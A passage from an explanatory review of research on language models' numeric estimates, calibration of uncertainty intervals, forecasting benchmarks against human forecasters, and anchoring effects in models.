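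For percentages, the comparison favors the model because the baseline starts from a flat distribution between 0 and 100%, which has the same effect as adding an imaginary "yes" and "no" to the sample. If 5% of a group has a disease and none of the five people drawn has it, the baseline estimate is one in seven, or 14%. A model's guess of 12% would beat that, despite being more than twice the true rate. This probably accounts for some of o4-mini's wins against five observations on the health questions.

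The number of observations that a model's predictions are worth therefore depends on the question and on the method that uses the observations. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, define it as the smallest number of observations a chosen algorithm needs to learn to predict at least as well as the language model. They gave models details about individual respondents to a US household survey, such as age, occupation and education, and asked for predictions about each person. The models' predictions were worth about 20 observations for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership.

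A user may also have the overall result of a survey, which may be a more accurate guide to one group than a small sample of that group. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) tested estimates of how 20 demographic and political groups answered questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Estimates made from scratch by two small open-weight models, OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, were as accurate as samples of 6 and 8 group members, respectively. Using the result for all respondents as the estimate was as accurate as a sample of 36. OpenEstimate did not make this comparison, so the models it tested might also have been less accurate than the overall average.

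### Why a weak guess can still help

On salaries, o4-mini's guess alone beat a sample of 30 on only 8.7% of questions, yet adding the guess to that sample improved the estimate on 70.5%. The reason is that the guess and the sample have different errors, which partly cancel. If the guess is as accurate as m observations and the user has n more, the best combination is

combined estimate = (m × guess + n × sample average) / (m + n),

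and it is as accurate as m + n observations. A guess worth five observations doubles the value of a sample of five and cuts its typical error by 29%. With a sample of 30, it still cuts the error by 7%.

In practice the user doesn't know m and has to calculate it from the model's stated uncertainty. In the example, the model's standard deviation of 4 kg implies that its guess would be as informative as a sample of (22 / 4)² people, or about 30. If five people from the group average 105 kg, the combined estimate is (30 × 90 + 5 × 105) / 35, or 92.1 kg. That is off by 1.9 kg, while the guess was off by 4 kg and the sample average by 11 kg.

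An overconfident model can make the combined estimate less accurate than the data alone. If a guess is worth 5 observations but its stated uncertainty gives it the weight of 100, combining it with a sample of 30 gives an estimate about as accurate as 8 observations. This may be why adding the guess stopped helping at 30 observations on the health questions, where the stated distributions were too narrow. On salaries they were too wide, so the guess got little weight and rarely did much harm. Overconfidence doesn't explain the funding results, where the distributions were also too narrow but the guess still helped. That may be because a few companies raise far more money than the rest, and a sample that includes one of them can have an average so high that even a poor guess improves it.

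Selby and colleagues examined how much data models' estimates were implied to be worth and how much they were actually worth, using older models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. When a model gives its estimate as a beta distribution, the sum of the two parameters is roughly the number of observations the estimate is implied to be worth. On questions about percentages in fields such as healthcare and marketing, Mistral 7B occasionally gave distributions that implied a thousand observations or more. In a separate test, models described typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. Their distributions often fit the weather records so poorly that two days of data, the minimum for the comparison, did better.

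Selby and colleagues also compared models with six psychologists who had given distributions for typical results in their fields. For the difference between two groups, most models centered on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 centered on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' distributions were very different from the psychologists'. Telling a model to play an expert in a different subfield made no noticeable difference. The psychologists disagreed with each other, so this comparison can't show which distributions were closest to the truth.

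Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the same kind of combination with newer models and with data that no model could have seen in training. They used 1,434 home sales recorded in New York City in May and June 2026. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite guessed how strongly each of eight features, such as characteristics of the building, affects the price, and a statistical model then adjusted these guesses to fit a sample of sales. With 20 sales, the guesses reduced the error in predicted prices by 5.8% relative to the best standard method. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and had disappeared by 100. Gemini could still have learned from older sales what makes a home expensive, but a good estimator should use that kind of knowledge.

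The benefit was not reliable. Across 18 other data sets, guesses from the same model clearly improved predictions on six and made them between 8.8% and 57% worse on four. Asking the model 20 times and averaging its answers came no closer to the truth than asking once, because the answers shared the same errors.

### Width and direction of the errors

In OpenEstimate, the models' distributions were too narrow for funding and health and too wide for salaries, so a single correction factor for all subjects would make some of them worse. Calibration was worst for funding, where even the best models' distributions included 80% of the true values only within three standard deviations of the mean, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated normal distribution.

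The models compare similarly with five observations on the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution and is lower for better estimates. On salaries, o4-mini's score was 2.42 times that of five observations. On health it was 1.17 times, and on funding the two were about equal. The larger models and the reasoning models generally did better, but no model was best in every domain.

Renda and colleagues also checked whether the models tended to guess too high or too low. They divided each of the models' distributions into four equally probable parts. If a model is calibrated, a quarter of the true values fall in each part. All the models had more than a quarter in the lowest part, which means they tended to overestimate. On funding, too many true values also fell in the highest part, as happens when distributions are too narrow.

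Even if a model's distributions are too wide or too narrow on average, a user could still tell which guesses to trust if wider distributions had larger errors. They did for health, but not consistently for funding or salaries.

Renda and colleagues changed how they queried GPT-4o and o4-mini, with little effect on accuracy or calibration. They asked for the parameters directly, for five quantiles, or for a mean and standard deviation. They also varied the system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, and either the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, or the amount of reasoning.

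### Newer models

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), the closest later study, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of reasoning. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

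The wording may have contributed to these very low figures. One sample question asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", a term that in statistics usually describes the sampling error of a survey. In a survey of a few thousand people, that error is only about two percentage points either way. A model that interpreted the question this way would give a narrow range even if it was unsure of the answer. The OpenEstimate prompt avoids this ambiguity by specifying what the uncertainty should be about.

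More reasoning gave no consistent improvement. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% to 39% when it reasoned at medium instead of low effort, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. Across the models, more effort produced wider intervals without significantly better coverage. In a smaller test with four models, web search made answers worse more often than better, and it more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error. Because the statistic itself was never published, a search may instead find one for a different group and lead the model to use it.

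Hobor and colleagues found that models underestimated percentages from NHANES, whereas OpenEstimate found that models tended to overestimate. In Hobor and colleagues' study, the median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. OpenEstimate's health questions include averages such as weight and cholesterol as well as percentages, and its models were older, so either difference might explain the reversal. Language models therefore do not always overestimate, even on data from the same survey.

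Claude Opus 5.5 is the most recent model for which anyone has measured how many observations a guess is worth. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked it what share of a benchmark's questions a named AI system would answer correctly. On 277 combinations of system and benchmark, its estimates were as accurate as those made by grading four of the system's answers (90% interval 0 to 10). On 400 other combinations, they were as accurate as those made by grading eight.

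These figures are close to OpenEstimate's five, although the model is much more capable. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and the value again depends on how variable the answers are. The model may also have remembered some results, since many of the benchmarks and systems were older than its training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no data. On eight benchmarks released after that date, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked pairs of systems correctly only 2 percentage points more often than if it had always picked the newer system as better, and the 90% interval included zero. Lack of memory may not fully explain this, because Shan and colleagues found that newer systems were also harder to rank with a simple statistical method that used only their names, developers and release dates.

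## Numeric forecasts checked against later events

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a forecasting question, as it might have for a quiz question, because no training text contains next month's gasoline price. A statistics office or company eventually publishes the actual figure, so nobody has to write an answer key.

Waiting for the outcome is slow, however, so researchers often run a backtest, which asks about past events that the model supposedly hasn't read about. The answer can leak in again, because the model's training data may run later than its official cutoff date, or a search tool may return a page that someone updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus and of outside research, describes a system that seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd on 177 past questions, but another researcher could not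 reproduce the result on different questions. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. The review cites an experiment that measured a 52% gap in forecasting scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

### How QuantSightBench works

QuantSightBench (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) is a backtest of numeric forecasts. A program generated its 1,000 questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the questions concern business, finance and technology, and almost a fifth concern politics. All eleven models had official cutoff dates before September 2025, and their search tool covered only about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025.

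These precautions keep out later articles, but they don't ensure that the answer was still unknown in August. The paper prints three sample questions, and at least two were already settled by then. One is how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments had agreed on $300 billion at the United Nations conference in Baku in November 2024. Another is how many deaths authorities had confirmed by October 2025 in that June's Air India crash. Indian investigators had already reported the answer, 260, in July. Qin and Andriushchenko filtered out questions that a model could answer from memory or from the articles, but the filter evidently missed some. If many others are like these, coverage on open questions is lower than the benchmark suggests.

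The source of the questions could also bias the results in the other direction. Each question is based on a figure reported in an article, and a record harvest is more likely to make the news than an ordinary one. A benchmark built from news may therefore contain a disproportionate number of surprising values, which would make even well-calibrated intervals look too narrow.

### Coverage of the 90% intervals

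Qin and Andriushchenko tested the models in three settings. In the first, a model saw only the question. In the second, it also saw a short background text. In the third, it could search the news articles any number of times. The model then gave a lower bound, a median and an upper bound. The table shows coverage with search for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
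| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the eleven models reached 90%. The standard error on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall, though it could explain the order of the models in the middle of the table. If errors followed a bell curve, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals would be about three quarters as wide as they should be, and DeepSeek v3.2's about half.

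Judging by the interval scores, some misses were probably far too large for that kind of correction. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 7.00 on the log scale, and its intervals missed 26.4% of the answers. For a 90% interval, each log unit between the answer and the nearer end of the interval adds a 20-point penalty. If the logarithms are natural and a typical interval spans a factor of two, the missed answers were on average about a factor of three outside the interval. Few forecasts of death tolls or budget deficits should be that far off.

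Wrong units could produce such a score. If the answer should be a number of people but the model gives it in millions, the answer is off by a factor of a million, which adds 276 points. Two such answers in a hundred would raise the average score by 5.5. Nobody has published a count of these errors in QuantSightBench, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of the best open-source forecasting bots lost 80 points on one Metaculus question because of a single units bug.

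Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that newer generations of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models outperformed their predecessors. The evidence is weak for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4's intervals contained the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1's, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 also had the better interval score, because its intervals were narrower or missed by less.

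Background information generally improved both coverage and interval scores, and the search tool helped GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 most. However, GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76–78% of the answers with background alone and 74.6% with search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage also fell, from 70–73% to 68.0%. This may be because a relevant article makes a model more certain as well as more accurate, and coverage falls if the intervals shrink faster than the errors.

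### Reasoning effort and the requested probability

Four models answered the questions at different levels of reasoning effort, with background but no search. Gemini 3 Pro had no medium setting.

| Model | Coverage, low effort | Medium | High | Interval score, low effort | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 6.74 |
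| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% | 8.62 | 8.29 |

More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage by seven points. It made little difference to GPT-5.1, which did best at medium effort, and the other two models improved slightly. Even at high effort, all four remained at least 14 points below the target. When Hobor and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 for unpublished statistics, extra reasoning did not improve its accuracy. Reasoning may help more with forecasts because the model can consider past values, trends and events that could interrupt them.

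Naming a probability in the prompt affected coverage more than reasoning did for most of these models. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without saying how likely it should be to contain the answer, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who asks only for "a range" will therefore tend to get one that is even more overconfident.

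GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also gave wider intervals when the prompt asked for 95% instead of 80%, but they didn't widen them enough, and the shortfall grew as the requested probability rose. They still did better in this respect than GPT-4o-mini did in FermiEval, where its coverage hardly changed with the requested probability.

### Wider intervals on harder questions

The models gave wider intervals on questions where their errors were larger, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that the models partly recognize hard questions. Part of this pattern may arise because they divided both the width of the interval and the error of its midpoint by the true value. Suppose a model answers "80 to 120" to two questions, and the true values are 100 and 50. The relative width is 0.4 for the first question and 0.8 for the second, and the relative error rises from 0 to 1. The second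 interval looks wider and less accurate, although the model gave the same answer twice. True values above the interval have the opposite but much weaker effect, because an estimate below the truth can't have a relative error of more than 100%.

Dividing the width by the model's own median would avoid this problem. The number of searches is also informative, since the model chooses it before anyone compares the forecast with the answer. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Models search longer when the first articles don't settle the question, so the questions with five searches were harder, and this difficulty, rather than the extra searching, probably lowered coverage. If the models had widened their intervals enough on the harder questions, coverage would have been the same in both groups. They were close to calibrated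 on the easy questions and very overconfident on the hard ones, as in LifeEval.

### Grouping questions by the outcome

QuantSightBench also reports in its abstract that calibration "degrades sharply at extreme magnitudes". When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. A perfect forecaster can show the same pattern, so the drop alone is not a reason to distrust models with large numbers.

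Suppose a forecaster has to predict how many views each of 1,000 new videos will get in its first month. Ordinary channels post 900 of them, and famous channels post the other 100. The forecaster knows the odds exactly and gives a 90% interval of 1,000 to 100,000 views for an ordinary channel's video and 100,000 to 10 million for a famous channel's. In each group, 5% of the videos end up below the interval and 5% above it.

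| | Below the interval | Inside | Above | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grouped by forecast* | | | | |
| Ordinary channels (900) | 45 | 810 | 45 | 90% |
| Famous channels (100) | 5 | 90 | 5 | 90% |
| *Grouped by outcome* | | | | |
| Up to 100,000 views (860) | 50 | 810 | 0 | 94% |
| More than 100,000 views (140) | 0 | 90 | 50 | 64% |

Coverage is only 64% for the 140 videos with more than 100,000 views, even though the forecaster made no mistakes. Selecting videos with high view counts includes 45 from ordinary channels that did surprisingly well, but excludes only five from famous channels that did surprisingly badly. Judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes makes good forecasters look bad, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

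The size of this effect depends on the questions. With 500 videos of each kind, upward and downward surprises would cancel, and coverage would be 90% in both groups. The effect is also smaller when intervals are narrow. If the interval is 250,000 to 300,000 deaths or dollars, the outcome is unlikely to fall into a different group. Most questions about next quarter's sales or an annual deficit probably have similarly narrow intervals, so grouping by outcome may explain only part of the drop that Qin and Andriushchenko found.

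Whole-number answers may also explain part of the difference in coverage between small and large quantities. Someone forecasting the number of goals in a match usually can't choose a range that holds exactly 90% of the probability, and the smallest range that holds at least 90% may hold 95%. This raises coverage for answers between 1 and 10 but has almost no effect on answers in the millions.

Neither explanation accounts for Gemini 3 Pro's average interval score of 23.7 on the largest values. Even if half of its intervals for these values had missed, the average miss would have been about a factor of ten. Unit errors again seem a likely cause, because articles often report large quantities in thousands, millions or billions. If so, the model's estimates may be fairly accurate apart from their units, and a user can often catch the error by checking them.

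A fair test would group the questions by something known before the outcome, such as the model's own median, which QuantSightBench already collects. A calibrated forecaster would have 90% coverage in every group. Grouping by the median would also be useful in practice, because a user sees the forecast and not the outcome. However, each model would sort the questions differently, and its large overestimates would tend to fall in its own top group. To compare models on the same large quantities, the test could instead group questions by the last value published before the forecast, such as the previous year's deficit.

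### Live tournaments on Metaculus

A live tournament prevents leaks because forecasters must answer before the event. Metaculus runs one called FutureEval, in which AI systems known as bots compete with each other and with ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it chose for their records on the platform. The best bots search several news sources, query one or more models repeatedly, and combine the answers.

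To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the Pros into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 60%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it 49%.

The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ slightly, because results vary so much from question to question that the tournament could miss a small difference. Pros still took the first four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros,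 so the summer result applies only to the best systems and not to AI forecasts in general.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* breaks down the spring scores by type of question.

| Type of question | Bot team's score, second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

The bots did better than the Pros on numeric questions, such as the average price of gasoline in April 2026. But the Pros answered only 27 numeric questions, 21 of them on a continuous scale, and Metaculus warns against giving the breakdown much weight. The result is still the most relevant tournament result for this subject, because numeric questions require forecasters to submit a whole distribution. The score compares how much probability density each team placed at the true value. If a team's distributions were half as wide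 as they should be, it would on average place less than half as much density there as a calibrated team with the same best guesses. The bots were therefore probably not much more overconfident than the Pros, unless their best guesses were much better.

However, Metaculus rejects a bot's numeric forecast if it puts almost no probability inside the expected range, so the worst mistakes, such as answering in the wrong units, often don't count. In QuantSightBench, such answers receive the full penalty.

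### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

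The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so they and the current systems answered different questions. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Some critics doubt that the scores measure independent forecasting. Part of the benchmark comes from prediction markets, where forecasters can see the current market price. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has examined whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly aggregate market prices. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer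 because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. It applies less to the rest of the benchmark, which draws on data such as stock prices and economic statistics. In early results on that part, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

ForecastBench contains only yes-or-no questions, even about quantities, so it can't show whether a model's intervals are wide enough. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in fall 2026.

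### Why good forecasters can still give narrow intervals

A yes-or-no question tests a numeric forecast at only one point. Suppose the best possible forecast for a company's sales is a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Another forecaster has the right mean but believes the standard deviation is 5. Their 90% intervals run from about 92 to 108 and contain the truth only 59% of the time.

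ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how much the overconfident forecaster loses on four possible questions.

| Will sales exceed … | Correct probability | Overconfident forecast | Average loss in Brier score |
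|---|---|---|---|
| 100? | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 105? | 31% | 16% | 0.022 |
| 110? | 16% | 2% | 0.018 |
| 120? | 2% | 0% | 0.001 |

The loss is never greater than 0.026, and it is close to zero when the threshold is near the middle or far in the tail. Better information about the likely level of sales could easily offset it. A system could therefore match superforecasters on yes-or-no questions while giving intervals half as wide as they should be.

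Parity also means matching people, who tend to be overconfident themselves. QuantSightBench had no human participants, so nobody knows how often Pros' 90% intervals would have contained the correct answers to its questions. If they had done so 75% of the time, GPT-5.4 would have matched the Pros and still fallen 15 percentage points short of the 90% target.

Finally, the tournament results come from teams of specialized systems, while QuantSightBench asked a single model for a single interval. Metaculus combines numeric forecasts by averaging their distributions, and the result is wider than the individual forecasts whenever the forecasters disagree. If two bots forecast bell curves with 90% intervals of 90 to 110 and 110 to 130, the average of the curves has a 90% interval of about 92 to 128. The team's interval is about 36 wide, compared with 20 for each bot, because it also includes the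 uncertainty implied by their disagreement, which neither bot stated.

Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast doesn't get the extra research or the averaging. Metaculus also ran 65 simpler bots, which each searched the news, answered the same prompt five times and combined the results. The best of them in spring 2026 used GPT-5.1 and came 18th out of 173. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems in November 2026, and expected them to match top human forecasters by the end of the year. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that even the specialized systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. De Neufville works with a company that builds one.

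## Experiments on anchoring

Real requests often contain a number that could distort the answer, unlike the questions in most of the tests so far. Someone who asks for a sales forecast may mention the company's target, and someone who asks what a used car is worth may mention the seller's price. Such a number is an anchor if it pulls the estimate toward itself. To measure this effect, researchers put different numbers in the same question and compare the answers. They can do this without knowing the true value, but they need it to tell whether the anchor made the answers worse.

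### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of participants, they spun a wheel of fortune that was marked from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

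Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a standard measure of the effect. They first had one group estimate each quantity without an anchor. They then took a low and a high value from the range of that group's answers and used them as anchors for two other groups. The anchoring index is

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

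Suppose the anchors are 100 and 1,000, and the median estimates are 300 and 750. The estimates differ by 450 and the anchors by 900, so the anchoring index is 0.5. It would be 0 if the anchors had no effect, and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The wheel experiment gives 20/55, or 0.36. The usual figure for people, from Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, is about 0.49.

Some studies calculate the anchoring index with logarithms, for the same reason that other tests measure errors as factors. In the example, the high estimate is 2.5 times the low one, and the high anchor is 10 times the low one, so the index is log 2.5 / log 10, or 0.40. When the anchors are far apart, this index can differ noticeably from the one calculated without logarithms.

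A common explanation of anchoring is that people who consider whether a quantity equals the anchor think of evidence that it does. If they are asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles, for example, they may recall how many countries it crosses, which then influences their estimate of its length. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* uses this to explain why a number can bias people's judgment even if they know it is random, and notes that implausibly extreme anchors also have this effect. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, had people compare each of thirteen objects with its own random anchor, all on the same scale, before estimating anything. Each anchor still influenced the estimate for its object, even though people had seen the other twelve.

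### Two kinds of anchor in SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven language models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people selected them and looked up the answers. The results below come from the paper's March 2026 revision.

Sixty questions follow the design of the wheel experiment but don't use a wheel. The model first says whether the quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, then gives an estimate in the same conversation. One question asks how much water the world's avocado growers use each year. The reference answer is 6.9 billion cubic meters, and the anchors are 3.65 billion and 10.85 billion. Huang and colleagues ran most models 100 times with each anchor. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index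 was above 0.4.

The other forty questions come after a sentence containing an irrelevant number. For example, the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then has to give the weight of a pelican in kilograms. For these questions, Huang and colleagues compared answers with and without the sentence. They counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

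| Model | Average index, higher-or-lower questions | Share of these anchored | Share anchored by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |
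| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |

Larger models and reasoning models were generally less anchored. Huang and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the usual anchoring index for people and conclude that most models are anchored at least as strongly as people. That is true of six of the eleven models, but GPT-4o and both reasoning models were below the human range.

Both measures probably overstate the effect. They ignore the direction of the shift, so a model whose answers moved away from the anchors would also appear anchored. For example, if a slot machine showing 114 made a model lower its estimate of a pelican's weight, the question could still count as anchored under the 20% threshold. That threshold can also include random variation. A model's answers to the same question vary from run to run even without an anchor, and small models' answers may vary a lot. The significance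 test rules out pure chance, but with 100 pairs of answers it can detect a small shift, and random variation can make up the rest of the 20% difference.

### Remedies tested on SynAnchors

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of all questions on which the model was still anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
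| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Telling the model to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Adding background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Asking it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on conversations without anchors | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Adjusting the output by comparing early and final layers (two versions) | 37.5%, 38.5% | 40.0%, 38.0% |
| Setting its own criteria before answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

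Differences of a few percentage points on 100 questions could easily be chance. The reported effect of further training is also too low, because Huang and colleagues included the questions used for training in the average at their original scores.

Background knowledge raised Llama's anchoring rate from 29.0% to 62.2% on the questions with an irrelevant number. The background often includes another figure, such as the 27.8 million households in the UK for a question about plastic waste. That figure can help with a calculation, but a small model may also treat it as another anchor.

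In the last remedy, the prompt asks the model how it would judge the quantity if nobody had given a reference value. The model writes up to 128 tokens of reasoning and then answers. This lowered the share of higher-or-lower questions on which Llama was anchored from 38.3% to 19.0%, and Qwen's from 43.3% to 34.5%. It didn't help with irrelevant numbers, where Qwen's share rose from 35.0% to 50.0%. Reasoning may have made the answers more varied, which would raise this measure even if the anchor had no more influence than before.

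### Certainty protects a model even when it is wrong

The same model can be strongly anchored on one question and hardly at all on another. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) investigated whether this depends on how certain the model is or on how accurate it is. The study used 50 questions from experiments on people and six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to predict text. Two had also been trained to follow instructions, and two had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

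One of Owusu and Feldman's questions is how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Before the question, the model reads that a slot machine stopped on 64, that it stopped on 79, or nothing. Owusu and Feldman calculated the probability each model gave to nine possible ages from 64 to 79, rather than having it write an answer, and measured how much of this probability moved when the slot machine was mentioned. If an anchor moves 10 percentage points from "70" to "79", the shift is 0.10.

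Certainty here means the highest probability that any of the nine answers had without an anchor. Each additional standard deviation of certainty was associated with a shift about 0.04 smaller. Accuracy made no significant difference once certainty was accounted for. The slot machine shifted a model's answer about as little when the model was confident of a wrong age as when it was confident of the right one. The main results also held on a larger set of 99 questions.

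The way a network turns scores into probabilities may explain much of this. Suppose a model is choosing between two ages, and the slot machine raises the score of one of them by 1 unit. If the two ages were equally likely, the probability of that age rises from 50% to 73%. If its probability was 1%, it rises only to 2.7%. The calculation is the same whether the answer the model favors is right or wrong, so a strongly held false belief is as hard to shift as a true one held equally strongly.

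This certainty differs from the confidence a model states, which for some models in LifeEval hardly changed with the question's difficulty. A user who can't see the underlying probabilities can estimate them roughly by asking the question several times in separate conversations without the anchor. If the answers vary widely, an anchor will probably have more influence.

The link between certainty and resistance to anchoring was stronger and more consistent across models after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Base models also became less anchored as certainty rose, but the Llama and Qwen versions differed in how much they resisted at the same level of certainty.

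High anchors also caused larger shifts than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. In the two instruction-following models, high anchors pulled the average answer upward on 78% to 86% of questions, while low anchors pulled it downward on only 50% to 64%, which is little better than chance. If this is true of models in general, the effects of a mixture of high and low anchors would not cancel out, and estimates would tend to be too high.

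The asymmetry may partly reflect the choice of anchors. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor in the example, 79, is off by one year and the low anchor, 64, by fourteen. A model that has partly learned his age at death would assign a much higher probability to 79 than to 64. Owusu and Feldman accounted for certainty and accuracy, but not for how plausible each anchor was. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines what happens inside the network.

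### Known facts and invented quantities

Anchoring affects people most strongly when they are unsure, but it also affects them on subjects they know something about. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B behaved quite differently in a September 2026 experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked the model general-knowledge questions and questions about invented commodities, for which it could not have learned any figures.

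Bose also varied the instructions. In half the trials, they told the model it was in a study of anchoring bias, and in the other half they presented the task as a routine estimate. This matters because models are trained on many descriptions of famous psychology experiments and may give the answers expected of a participant. Some instructions also included a sentence describing the model as agreeable or skeptical. Each combination produced 150 to 160 usable answers.

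| Type of question | Instructions | Skeptical | No personality | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Routine estimate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Known facts | Anchoring study | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | Routine estimate | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented quantities | Anchoring study | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

These are median anchoring indices. On known facts, the model gave the same answer whichever anchor it saw. On invented quantities, it roughly repeated the anchor. An index slightly above 1 means the estimates were a little further apart than the anchors.

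Mentioning the anchoring study made almost no difference. In another of Bose's experiments, several other participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the task looked routine, but did so 83% of the time when the instructions named the famous conformity experiment. The anchoring results therefore probably don't come from the model playing the part of an anchored participant.

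For 3% to 4% of the invented quantities, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Bose used medians so that these few answers wouldn't dominate the result.

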